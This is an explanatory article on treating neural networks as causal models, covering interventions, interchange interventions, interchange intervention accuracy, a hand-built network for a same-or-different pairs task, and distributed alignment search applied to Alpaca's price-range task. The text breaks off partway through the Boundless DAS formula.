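# Interpreting neural networks as causal models: turning interventions on high-level variables into edits of weights and activations

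## Two descriptions of one network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of them, but a modern language model has billions, and listing them explains very little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks work inside, therefore look for a second description of the same network. This description is a short algorithm over variables that people understand, such as "the two shapes match" or "the city is in France".

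A short algorithm can predict the network's answers correctly without describing how the network reaches them. What-if questions help to detect this. Suppose the algorithm has a step that checks whether two shapes match, and we force that step to output "yes" when the shapes differ. If the algorithm describes how the network works, some change to the network's weights or activations should make it give the same answer as the altered algorithm. Finding that change and understanding what it proves requires a few terms from the study of causation.

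### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the other inputs are 0 or 1, and three rules do the rest:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
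- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A cook connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on. The gas level and the flame are both 3, and the meat comes out at 3, which means well done.

An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually by fixing the variable to a chosen value, and recomputes everything downstream. To intervene on the flame, strike out its rule and write Flame = 1. The meat is now rare. The gas level stays at 3, because nothing upstream of the flame has changed. Turning the knob down to 1 would also have produced rare meat, but with a gas level of 1, so it answers a question about the knob and not about the flame. (To set the flame by itself, the encyclopedia suggests, one might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match.)

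### A network is already a causal model

A neuron in a network takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights every time.

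Language models are mostly transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

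The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. The stream at any depth is the original input vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

An interpretable variable need not be stored in a single neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two neurons store two yes-or-no variables, A and B, in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. When A and B are both 1, the neurons' activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. When A changes to 0 and B stays at 1, the activations become 0.34 and 0.94. Because each neuron carries information about both variables, overwriting either neuron alone would disturb both A and B. Changing only A requires moving the activations along a direction that involves both neurons. A set of such directions spans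 a subspace, which in a real model may involve thousands of neurons.

A neural network counts as a causal model without any new theory, because its activations are variables and its weights fix the rule for each one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works for transformers. The input corresponds to the grill's knob and igniter, and it determines the activations and outputs. An intervention sets an activation to a new value and runs the rest of the network forward. McGrath and colleagues also caution that treating a network as a causal model of its own computation does not imply that the network has learned to reason about causes in the world.

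Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) open *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by imagining neuroscientists who could record and alter any activity in a brain with unlimited precision. Researchers who study artificial networks are more or less in that position, limited mainly by computing power.

Researchers can edit a network's activations or its weights. An activation edit changes the network's internal values during one run and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight edit is a lasting change to the network's parameters, so it alters the computation on every input. A weight edit that works well on the intended inputs may therefore cause errors on inputs that nobody considered.

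### From readable variables to numbers

So the network comes with a complete causal model, but that model is nearly useless for answering people's questions about the network. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) describes this difficulty for image classifiers. A user wants to know whether the network would still have detected a pedestrian if it had not detected a head, but the user can intervene only on neurons, and none of them is labelled "head".

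Getting from the question to an edit requires three choices. The first is a proposed high-level model, which consists of readable variables and the rules that connect them. The second is a proposed alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the network's state stands for which variable. The third is a rule that turns each high-level intervention into an edit of weights or activations.

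The alignment map often doesn't settle the last choice. It turns numbers into readable values and discards detail, so many activation patterns may count as "the shapes match". To set that value in the network, one has to pick one of those patterns. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore defines one map for states and another for interventions, and treats the second as part of the hypothesis under test. If matching interventions on the two models have matching effects, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

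Activations in a layer vary together in complicated ways. Harradon and colleagues warned that an edit that breaks these patterns can leave the network in a state that no input could produce. The output after such an edit may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

### Three kinds of causal question

Interpretability researchers ask causal questions of different strengths, and evidence that answers a weaker question does not settle a stronger one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal (a language model declining a harmful request) as the example.

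Recording a layer's activations over many prompts shows whether certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses. If the correlation is strong, an observer can predict refusal from that layer, but the layer might not produce the refusal, since something in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal.

To test what happens when we change part of the network, we can edit its activations, rerun the model on a set of prompts and see whether it refuses more often. A clear effect shows that the edit matters under the tested conditions, but other parts may also cause refusal. A weak effect doesn't show that the edited part had no role, because other parts may make up for the change. When McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts, a later attention layer often increased its contribution and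 partly compensated.

Some questions are about what would have happened on a particular input. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt, would it have refused had a certain activation been different? If the model has no randomness, rerunning it on the same prompt with that activation edited gives the activations and output it would have computed.

Language models usually choose their words at random, though, so rerunning the edited model gives a fresh sample rather than showing how the edit would have changed a sentence the original model wrote. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by separating the model's calculation from the randomness in sampling. It treats sampling as adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate word and choosing the word with the highest total. Given a finished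 sentence, the method draws random numbers consistent with it and reuses them in the edited model. The comparison showed side effects that averages can hide. For instance, interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions. The results depend on an assumption about how the randomness enters, because two descriptions of the sampling can predict the same result for every experiment and still imply different answers about what would have happened.

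A second gap remains even after replaying the noise. A rerun shows what would have happened if these few thousand numbers had been different, but this matches what would have happened if *the city had been in Italy* only when the alignment map is right and the edit changed nothing else.

Published claims often don't distinguish between these levels. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and they attribute it more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

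### Reading a variable is not the same as using it

The most common way to look for a variable inside a network is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from layer 10 whether the city is in France, then the activations there are correlated with the country. This doesn't show that the network works out the country at layer 10 or uses it later, because the probe is a separate program with its own training.

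*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes three integers i, j and k and has three hidden units. The first unit holds i + j and the third holds k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle unit affects the output. A probe can recover i + j from the first unit without error, but replacing that unit's value with any other number leaves the output unchanged.

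That network is contrived, but trained networks also show a mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacements flipped the prediction even though probes found little information about the count there, so a failed probe doesn't show that a location has no causal effect.

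*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into separate features and compares those a probe uses with those the model uses. Removing features used by both flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features used only by the probe.

Probes and interventions often agree. When Geiger and colleagues ran both on BERT, an older language model, for a task about logical relations between sentences, the results followed similar trends for most words and phrases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly recommends using probes to suggest where a variable might be, then intervening to check whether it is there.

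### Swapping values between runs

The standard intervention for this purpose is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. While the network runs on one input, the base input, the intervention gives a variable the value it takes on another, the source input. This avoids having to invent a value.

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper opens with the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, keeps the subtotal at some location, and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, the intervention adds the source subtotal, 9, to the base value of z, 3, which gives 12. To intervene on the network, we run the source input and save the activations at the suspected location. We then run the base input, replace the activations at that location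 with the saved ones, and let the later layers finish.

If the output is 12, the swap supports the hypothesis. If it is still 6, the pasted numbers had no effect on the answer, even if a probe could read them accurately. An output of 15 would suggest that the location already holds the total of all three numbers.

Each pasted value comes from a real run of the network, but the combination of pasted and untouched values may not occur in any real run.

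A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) measures partial success with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If they agree on 87 of 100 swaps, the IIA is 0.87.

Whether 0.87 is a good score depends partly on how many of the swaps should have changed the answer. Suppose the high-level model predicts the ordinary, unswapped answer in 60 of the 100 cases. A network that solves the task without using the chosen location will match on all 60 and still score 0.60. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy on the task. In their BERT experiments, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from swaps that involved a change in the output label, which removes most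 of these automatic matches.

The measured rate also varies by chance with the choice of swaps. Asiaee uses a simple, conservative bound under which 100 randomly drawn swaps estimate the true rate only to within about 0.14 at 95 percent confidence, so a measured rate of 0.87 is compatible with a true rate of 0.73 or higher. With 1,000 swaps, the margin shrinks to about 0.04. Both margins assume that the experimenter chose the number of swaps in advance rather than stopping when the score looked good.

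*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction leaves open which swaps to make. Asiaee gives the example of a high-level model with many variables, where the experimenter swaps each variable with some fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, most variables keep their values from the base run, while at 0.5 about half take their values from another input. Two labs could test the same network and the same alignment map at these two settings and correctly report different IIAs.

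## A hand-built network that compares two pairs

Checking that an edit to a network matches a step in an algorithm is easiest when the network and the algorithm are both small enough to work out on paper. In one suitably simple task from psychology, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. They do if the objects match within both pairs (two diamonds and two smiling faces) or within neither (a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown). If only one pair matches, the relations differ. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test for abstract thought in infants and animals. Pigeons have not managed the task. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, though two-year-olds and chimpanzees need some help from symbols.

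The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three rules:

- B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
- B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0

### The weights

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a network for this task by hand instead of training it. The network has four inputs, a first hidden layer of four units (u1 to u4), a second hidden layer of four units (v1 to v4) and one output. In the matrices below, each row corresponds to the unit a weight comes from and each column to the unit it goes to.

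```
        W1                     W2                  W3

  1  -1   0   0         1  -1   1   0            1
 -1   1   0   0         1  -1   1   0            1
  0   0   1  -1        -1   1   0   1           -0.99
  0   0  -1   1        -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

After each multiplication the network turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer therefore computes differences:

u1 = max(0, A1 − A2) and u2 = max(0, A2 − A1)

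The units u3 and u4 do the same for A3 and A4. If the first pair matches, u1 and u2 are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Write p for u1 + u2 and q for u3 + u4, so that p and q are 1 for a pair that differs and 0 for a pair that matches. The second layer then holds max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

|p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q)

An output of zero or less means "same relation", and a positive output means "different relations". (The network applies the negative-to-zero step here too, which doesn't affect the reading. The outputs below are the values before that step.)

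The minus signs in W3 correct a misprint. The published matrix has +0.99 twice, which would wrongly give +1.98 when neither pair matches. *Causal Abstraction* gives an output formula for a larger version of the network, and that formula subtracts the two terms. The weight is 0.99 instead of 1 because a weight of 1 would make the output exactly zero when only one pair matches, and that case would be indistinguishable from two matching pairs.

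With 0/1 inputs there are only four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Output | Network's answer | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | same | 1 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different | 0 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | different | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | same | 1 |

### What if the first pair had matched?

For the input (0, 1, 0, 1), neither pair matches. The first layer holds (0, 1, 0, 1), the second holds (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is −1.98, which means "same relation".

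Now suppose the first pair had matched. In the algorithm, we set B1 to 1 and leave everything else alone. B2 is still 0, so C becomes 0, meaning "different relations". In the network, u1 and u2 represent B1, and they hold (0, 0) on any input whose first pair matches. We overwrite them with (0, 0) and run the later layers. The second layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1) and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means "different relations".

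The second layer depends on the first only through p and q, so any values copied into u1 and u2 from another input lead to one of the four rows in the table. Every interchange intervention on B1, on B2 or on both therefore succeeds, and the IIA is exactly 1. For the larger network, which compares three shapes instead of two digits, Geiger and colleagues checked the swaps with code. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources.

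However, the alignment map in the hand-built example assigns B1 = 1 whenever u1 and u2 are equal, which includes (1, 1) as well as (0, 0). If we set u1 and u2 to (1, 1) on the same input, the second layer becomes (1, 0, 2, 1) and the output is 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97. This output means "same relation", but the algorithm with B1 = 1 gives the opposite answer.

No input can produce (1, 1), because u1 is positive only when A1 is larger than A2, and u2 only when A2 is larger than A1. The later layers add the two units, so they treat (1, 1) as a very large mismatch. A different alignment map, "B1 = 1 if both units are zero", would have labelled (1, 1) as a mismatch and predicted the output correctly. The two maps agree on every pattern that the network produces without intervention, so we couldn't choose between them from any number of ordinary runs.

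In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues deal with this by defining the map only on reachable values. If some input produces a given pattern in u1 and u2, the map gives that pattern the value B1 has on the same input. Other patterns get no value, and an edit that creates one doesn't count as an intervention on B1. This definition fails only if two inputs produce the same pattern while B1 takes different values on them. In that case the proposed location doesn't hold B1, and the hypothesis is wrong.

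Which activation patterns are reachable depends on the inputs we allow. Both pairs differ in the input (200, 0, 1, 0), but the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the network gets it wrong. The network matches the algorithm exactly when every input is 0 or 1, but this doesn't guarantee a match for other values. Nobody can list the reachable patterns in a large language model, which makes off-distribution edits much harder to recognise.

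### The same change made in the weights

Overwriting u1 and u2 affects only one run. To fix B1 = 1 on every input, we can set the first two columns of W1, which hold the weights into those units, to zero. This changes only four weights, because the rest are already zero. Both units are then always 0, and the network answers "same relation" exactly when the second pair matches. The algorithm does the same when B1 is fixed at 1, because C then equals B2.

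Fixing B1 = 0 also requires a bias on one of the units, a constant that the unit adds to its total before the negative-to-zero step. Without it, setting the incoming weights to zero would leave the units at (0, 0). A bias of 1 on u1 gives (1, 0) on every input, a pattern that a mismatched pair can produce. A bias of 1 on u2 would also work. The network now outputs "same relation" exactly when the second pair differs.

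We could also try to set B1 = 1 by cutting the outgoing weights of u1 and u2, which are the first two rows of W2. The answers would be right on every input. But on (0, 1, 0, 1) the two units would still hold (0, 1), so the value of B1 read from them would not be 1. The edit therefore counts as a failure only if we compare all the variables, not just the answers.

### When two causal models match exactly

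The strict definition compares all the variables. Let L be the low-level model, H the high-level model and i an intervention on L. Run means computing the value of every variable. The map τ (tau) turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on L into one on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, describes the idea behind this whole family of definitions: working at the detailed level and then abstracting should give the same result as abstracting first and working at the higher level.

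In our example, i sets the inputs to (0, 1, 0, 1) and the first two units to (0, 0). On the left side of the equation, we run the network and translate its state, which gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. On the right side, we translate the edit into "set B1 to 1", run the algorithm on the same inputs and get the same three values. If we instead try to set B1 to 1 by cutting the outgoing weights, the equation fails because the translated state has B1 = 0.

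*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced exact transformations for models with randomness, where the two sides of the equation are probability distributions. In one of its examples, researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their diet experiments contradicted each other. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. A diet can raise the total through either one, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify a single intervention with a single effect. "Make u1 and u2 equal" has the same problem, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy it but lead to different answers.

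Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. Suppose a high-level variable Y is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 is normally 1. Setting X2 to 0 makes Y equal to 1. Setting X1 to 0 as well makes Y equal to 0. At the low level, the second experiment adds a step to the first, but at the high level it would replace "Y = 1" with "Y = 0". Their definition rules out such a translation even if all the resulting numbers agree, because one could no longer reason about performing one intervention after another.

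The LessWrong post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* applies this definition to the practical question of which network weights to edit, and how, when someone asks what happens if a readable variable changes. We can use the equation to check a proposed answer, but not to find one. Rubenstein and colleagues note that they give no criterion for choosing among the possible exact transformations.

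### Grouping variables

Exact transformation can also match models that disagree about what causes what. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) compares a model in which X2 copies X1 with a model in which X1 and X2 are independent. If the only intervention allowed in the first is setting X1, and the only one allowed in the second is setting both variables to the same value, then each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 only in the first. This can happen because ω is chosen freely. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ, and also require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state.

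Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, fits the hand-built network. We sort the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that we ignore. Each high-level variable gets its value only from its own group, and the resulting maps must satisfy the equation above. In our network, u1 and u2 form the group for B1, u3 and u4 form the group for B2, and v1 to v4 are leftovers.

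An intervention on a high-level variable has to set the whole group that represents it. Beckers and Halpern illustrate why with 99 voters in three blocs of 33, where the high-level model keeps only each bloc's total. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc fixes its total, but setting only one vote does not. Similarly, setting u1 alone to 0 isn't an intervention on B1, because it makes the first pair look matched on the input (1, 0, 0, 1) but changes nothing on (0, 1, 0, 1).

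Geiger and colleagues show that any such grouping can be split into three steps. For the hand-built network, we first drop the second hidden layer and connect the first directly to the output. Then we merge u1 and u2 into one variable with three possible patterns, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and do the same for u3 and u4. Finally, we get the algorithm by merging values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "differs" and every output of zero or less becomes "same".

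Beckers and Halpern require the map to give every pattern in a group a value. Geiger and colleagues drop this requirement, so they can leave (1, 1) undefined.

The idea of grouping variables is much older than its use on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues trace it to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. They also point to a related idea in computer science, abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended the definitions to models that match only roughly, and IIA is one measure of such a match. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks.

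Researchers have continued to revise the definitions since. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that, under mild conditions, a weaker relation they call strong abstraction always amounts to constructive abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter definition that compares the models' individual rules as well as the results of interventions. It also reports that the field has no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

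### Replacing rules instead of fixing values

Each intervention so far has been a hard intervention, which fixes a variable to a value. A soft intervention gives the variable a new rule instead. For example, B2 could become 1 only when A3 and A4 are both 1, or it could depend on all four inputs. A more general operation, which Geiger and colleagues call an interventional, builds the new rule from the old one. For example, it could set B2 to the opposite of what it would have been.

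If hard interventions target different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one. Soft interventions on single variables combine the same way, but interventionals may not. For instance, reversing B2 twice restores the original rule. Some families of interventionals still combine like hard interventions, such as operations that each fix one digit of a whole-number variable. Setting the tens digit to 3 turns 472 into 432. This isn't a hard intervention on the number, because the new number depends on the old one, but it is a hard intervention on the tens digit if we treat each digit as a separate variable.

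Describing the same system with different variables, without losing any information, is a translation. The two rotated neurons in the previous section were an example. Geiger and colleagues also give a less comfortable one, a second circuit called M*, which solves the pairs task with the same inputs and these rules:

- D1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
- D2 = 1 if the two pairs show the same relation, computed directly from all four inputs
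- C = D2

No variable in M* records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this value, B2, from D1 and D2, because B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. B1 equals D1. For example, on the input (0, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 0 and D2 is 1, so B1 and B2 are both 0, which is correct because neither pair matches. We can also translate B1 and B2 back into D1 and D2.

Now ask again what would have happened if the first pair had matched. The natural edit is to set D1 to 1, but it does nothing to the answer, since C depends only on D2 and D2 doesn't use D1. To carry out "set B1 to 1" in M*, we have to replace two rules at once:

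- D1 becomes 1
- D2 becomes 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0

On (0, 1, 0, 1) this gives D2 = 0 and C = 0, as in the original algorithm. Under the intervention "set B1 to 0", D1 becomes 0 and D2 becomes 1 when A3 and A4 *differ*.

A single hard intervention in the algorithm thus requires coordinated replacements in the circuit, and even these replacements are right only if nobody has already intervened on B2. If B2 is fixed at 0 and we then set B1 to 1, D2 has to be 0 on every input, so its new rule must ignore A3 and A4. Geiger and colleagues need interventionals here because the new rule for D2 depends on the previous one.

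Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only if some translation of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. M* meets this necessary condition, but they leave open whether it implements the original algorithm.

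## The same task in a trained network, and price limits in Alpaca

In the hand-built network, u1 and u2 stood for B1 because the designers chose the weights that way. Training a network doesn't reveal which parts stand for which variables, so to test an algorithm against a trained network, researchers first have to find where each of the algorithm's variables might be. Between 2020 and 2023, they went from trying locations one by one to learning them by gradient descent, the same method of reducing error step by step that trains the networks.

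### Trying locations one at a time

Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the interchange intervention in 2020. A year later, Geiger and colleagues turned it into a procedure in which one writes down a high-level model, searches for a location for each variable, and runs swaps to check the match. The search looks easy for their three-number adder. If each number is between 0 and 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so one could try every swap at every location. If swaps at a location always give the right total, that location plays the role of x + y.

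A harder experiment, on real networks, used pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The network had to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A known algorithm solves the task by working up a tree. It compares matching words, then combines the results into relations between phrases and finally between the sentences. After training on the task, BERT got 88 percent of the hardest test set right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 percent.

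The tree has 14 intermediate variables. For each one, Geiger and colleagues copied whole activation vectors from one sentence pair's run into another's, one layer and token position at a time. They couldn't test every position, so they tried only the relevant words and a few marker tokens. Even so, each combination of variable and layer took more than an hour on average, and BERT had 154 combinations.

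They measured success with cliques instead of IIA. Two inputs are connected if swapping between them works in both directions, and a clique is a set of inputs that are all connected to one another, so the network passes every swap within it. Among 1,000 inputs, BERT had sizeable cliques for almost every variable, and the LSTM had much smaller ones. For the relation between the two object phrases ("book" and "chair", say), the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence. Probes could decode the same relation at nearly every location.

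BERT's success is less surprising given that its training data included labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences. The phrase pairs gave it many of the intermediate relations directly, and without them its test accuracy fell to 55 percent.

### Why searching over neurons fails

A whole activation vector can hold several variables at once, so a finer search would test groups of neurons within it, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 32 neurons has about 601 million groups of 16. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured rate of roughly one second per group, and at that rate the full search would take 19 years.

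More time wouldn't help if two variables share the same neurons. Their example again stores two variables at a 20-degree rotation, this time in the hidden neurons h1 and h2 of a network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. In the algorithm under test, the variable V1 copies the first input, the variable V2 copies the second, and the answer is true when both are 1.

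If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), changing V1 to its source value of 1 makes the algorithm output "true". In the network, the hidden neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Replacing only h1 gives an output of −0.26 and replacing only h2 gives −0.86, both of which mean "false". Replacing both gives "true", but this also copies V2, which is 1 in both inputs. With (1, 0) as the source, replacing both would give "false", while the algorithm would still give "true". No group of neurons therefore matches V1 in every case, although the network does contain both variables.

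### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for directions instead of neurons. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the activation vector at the chosen location in each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R.
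3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's answer after the same swap, and adjust R to bring the two closer.

In the small network, the correct R turns vectors back by 20 degrees. The base vector becomes (0, 1) and the source vector becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, which means "true", as the algorithm predicted.

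Written as a formula for one variable and one source, the edited activation vector is

h_new = R⁻¹ (P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

Here P₁ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. To swap several variables at once, we add one term per source, each with its own coordinates. R is an orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but doesn't change their lengths. The new activations still depend partly on the base input, which makes this a soft intervention on the neurons.

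DAS chooses R to minimise

Σ loss(network's output after the edit, high-level model's output after the matching swap)

where the sum runs over many choices of base and source. The loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. IIA itself would be a poor training signal because a slight turn of R usually changes no answers at all.

One swap doesn't determine the rotation. In the small network, turning back by 30 degrees instead of 20 also gives "true" for the swap above, with an output of 0.14. But the 30-degree rotation fails when the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). V1 is 1 in both, so swapping it should change nothing, yet the output drops to −0.16. Turning back by 10 degrees gets this second swap right but the first one wrong. Any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gets the V1 swap right for all 16 combinations of base and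 source, so a perfect IIA on yes-or-no answers identifies the direction only roughly.

### The pairs task again

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the pairs task from the hand-built example, with each object represented by a random vector. The trained network answered every test question correctly, including those with vectors that were not in its training data. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair matches and compares the results. The second computes only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The third stores the first object and does all the comparing at the end.

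The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight rotated coordinates for each variable. The neuron search tried groups of adjacent neurons and kept the best group. Half of the correct answers are "same", so guessing scores about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
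| | Neuron search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Whether the first pair matches | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| | Neuron search | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| The first object | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Neuron search | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The DAS figures are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training. In the first layer, DAS matched the natural algorithm on every swap, while the neuron search did little better than chance. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the closest assignment of single neurons, IIA fell to 0.73. By the second layer, even DAS did poorly, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

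The first two algorithms are compatible, since a network that computes both matches also computes the first one. In a larger network with 32 neurons per layer, both algorithms reached 0.99. The third algorithm is an alternative to these two, and DAS never got it above 0.55.

A location can also pass the test for "the first pair matches" without storing that fact. If it stores the two objects themselves and later layers compare them, copying both objects from the source also copies whether they match, so every swap succeeds. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, to look for the first object's identity. It scored 0.51, so the subspace seems to store whether the objects match and not the objects themselves.

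The same check gave a different result for BERT. Its task was to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the first word may or may not imply the second. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that acted as the relation between the words, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation inside that subspace recovered the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

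### Price limits in Alpaca

These networks were small or trained for one task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow general instructions. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if something costs between, say, 2.50 and 7.50 dollars and no otherwise, then gives an amount. Alpaca answered about 85 percent of these prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues used a simple task because the open models available in 2023 failed most of the multi-step problems they tried.

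They tested four algorithms, each of which would answer every prompt correctly:

- **Lower limit:** check whether the amount is above the lower limit, and leave the upper limit to the final step.
- **Both limits:** make the two checks separately, then say yes if both succeed.
- **Midpoint:** find the midpoint of the limits, and say yes if the amount is no further from it than half the distance between the limits.
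- **Interval:** store the two limits together and compare the amount with them at the end.

We can tell these algorithms apart only with swaps. Suppose the base prompt has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source prompt has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The correct answer to both is no. If we copy "the amount is above the lower limit" from the source, the base amount counts as high enough, and it is below 7.50, so the answer becomes yes. If we instead copy the source's midpoint, 6.00, the answer stays no because the base amount is 4.50 away from it, more than half the distance between the base limits. Copying the source's interval also gives no, because 1.50 is not between 3.50 and 8.50.

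Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and ordinary DAS needs the experimenter to decide in advance how many of them to swap. Trying every size would mean thousands of training runs. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced for this problem, learns the size along with the rotation. It puts the rotated coordinates in a row and gives each variable a stretch of the row between two movable boundaries. During training the boundaries are soft, and each coordinate k is a blend of base and source:

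new value = (1 − m) × base value + m × source value

m = sigmoid((k − start) / β) × sigmoid((end − k) / β)

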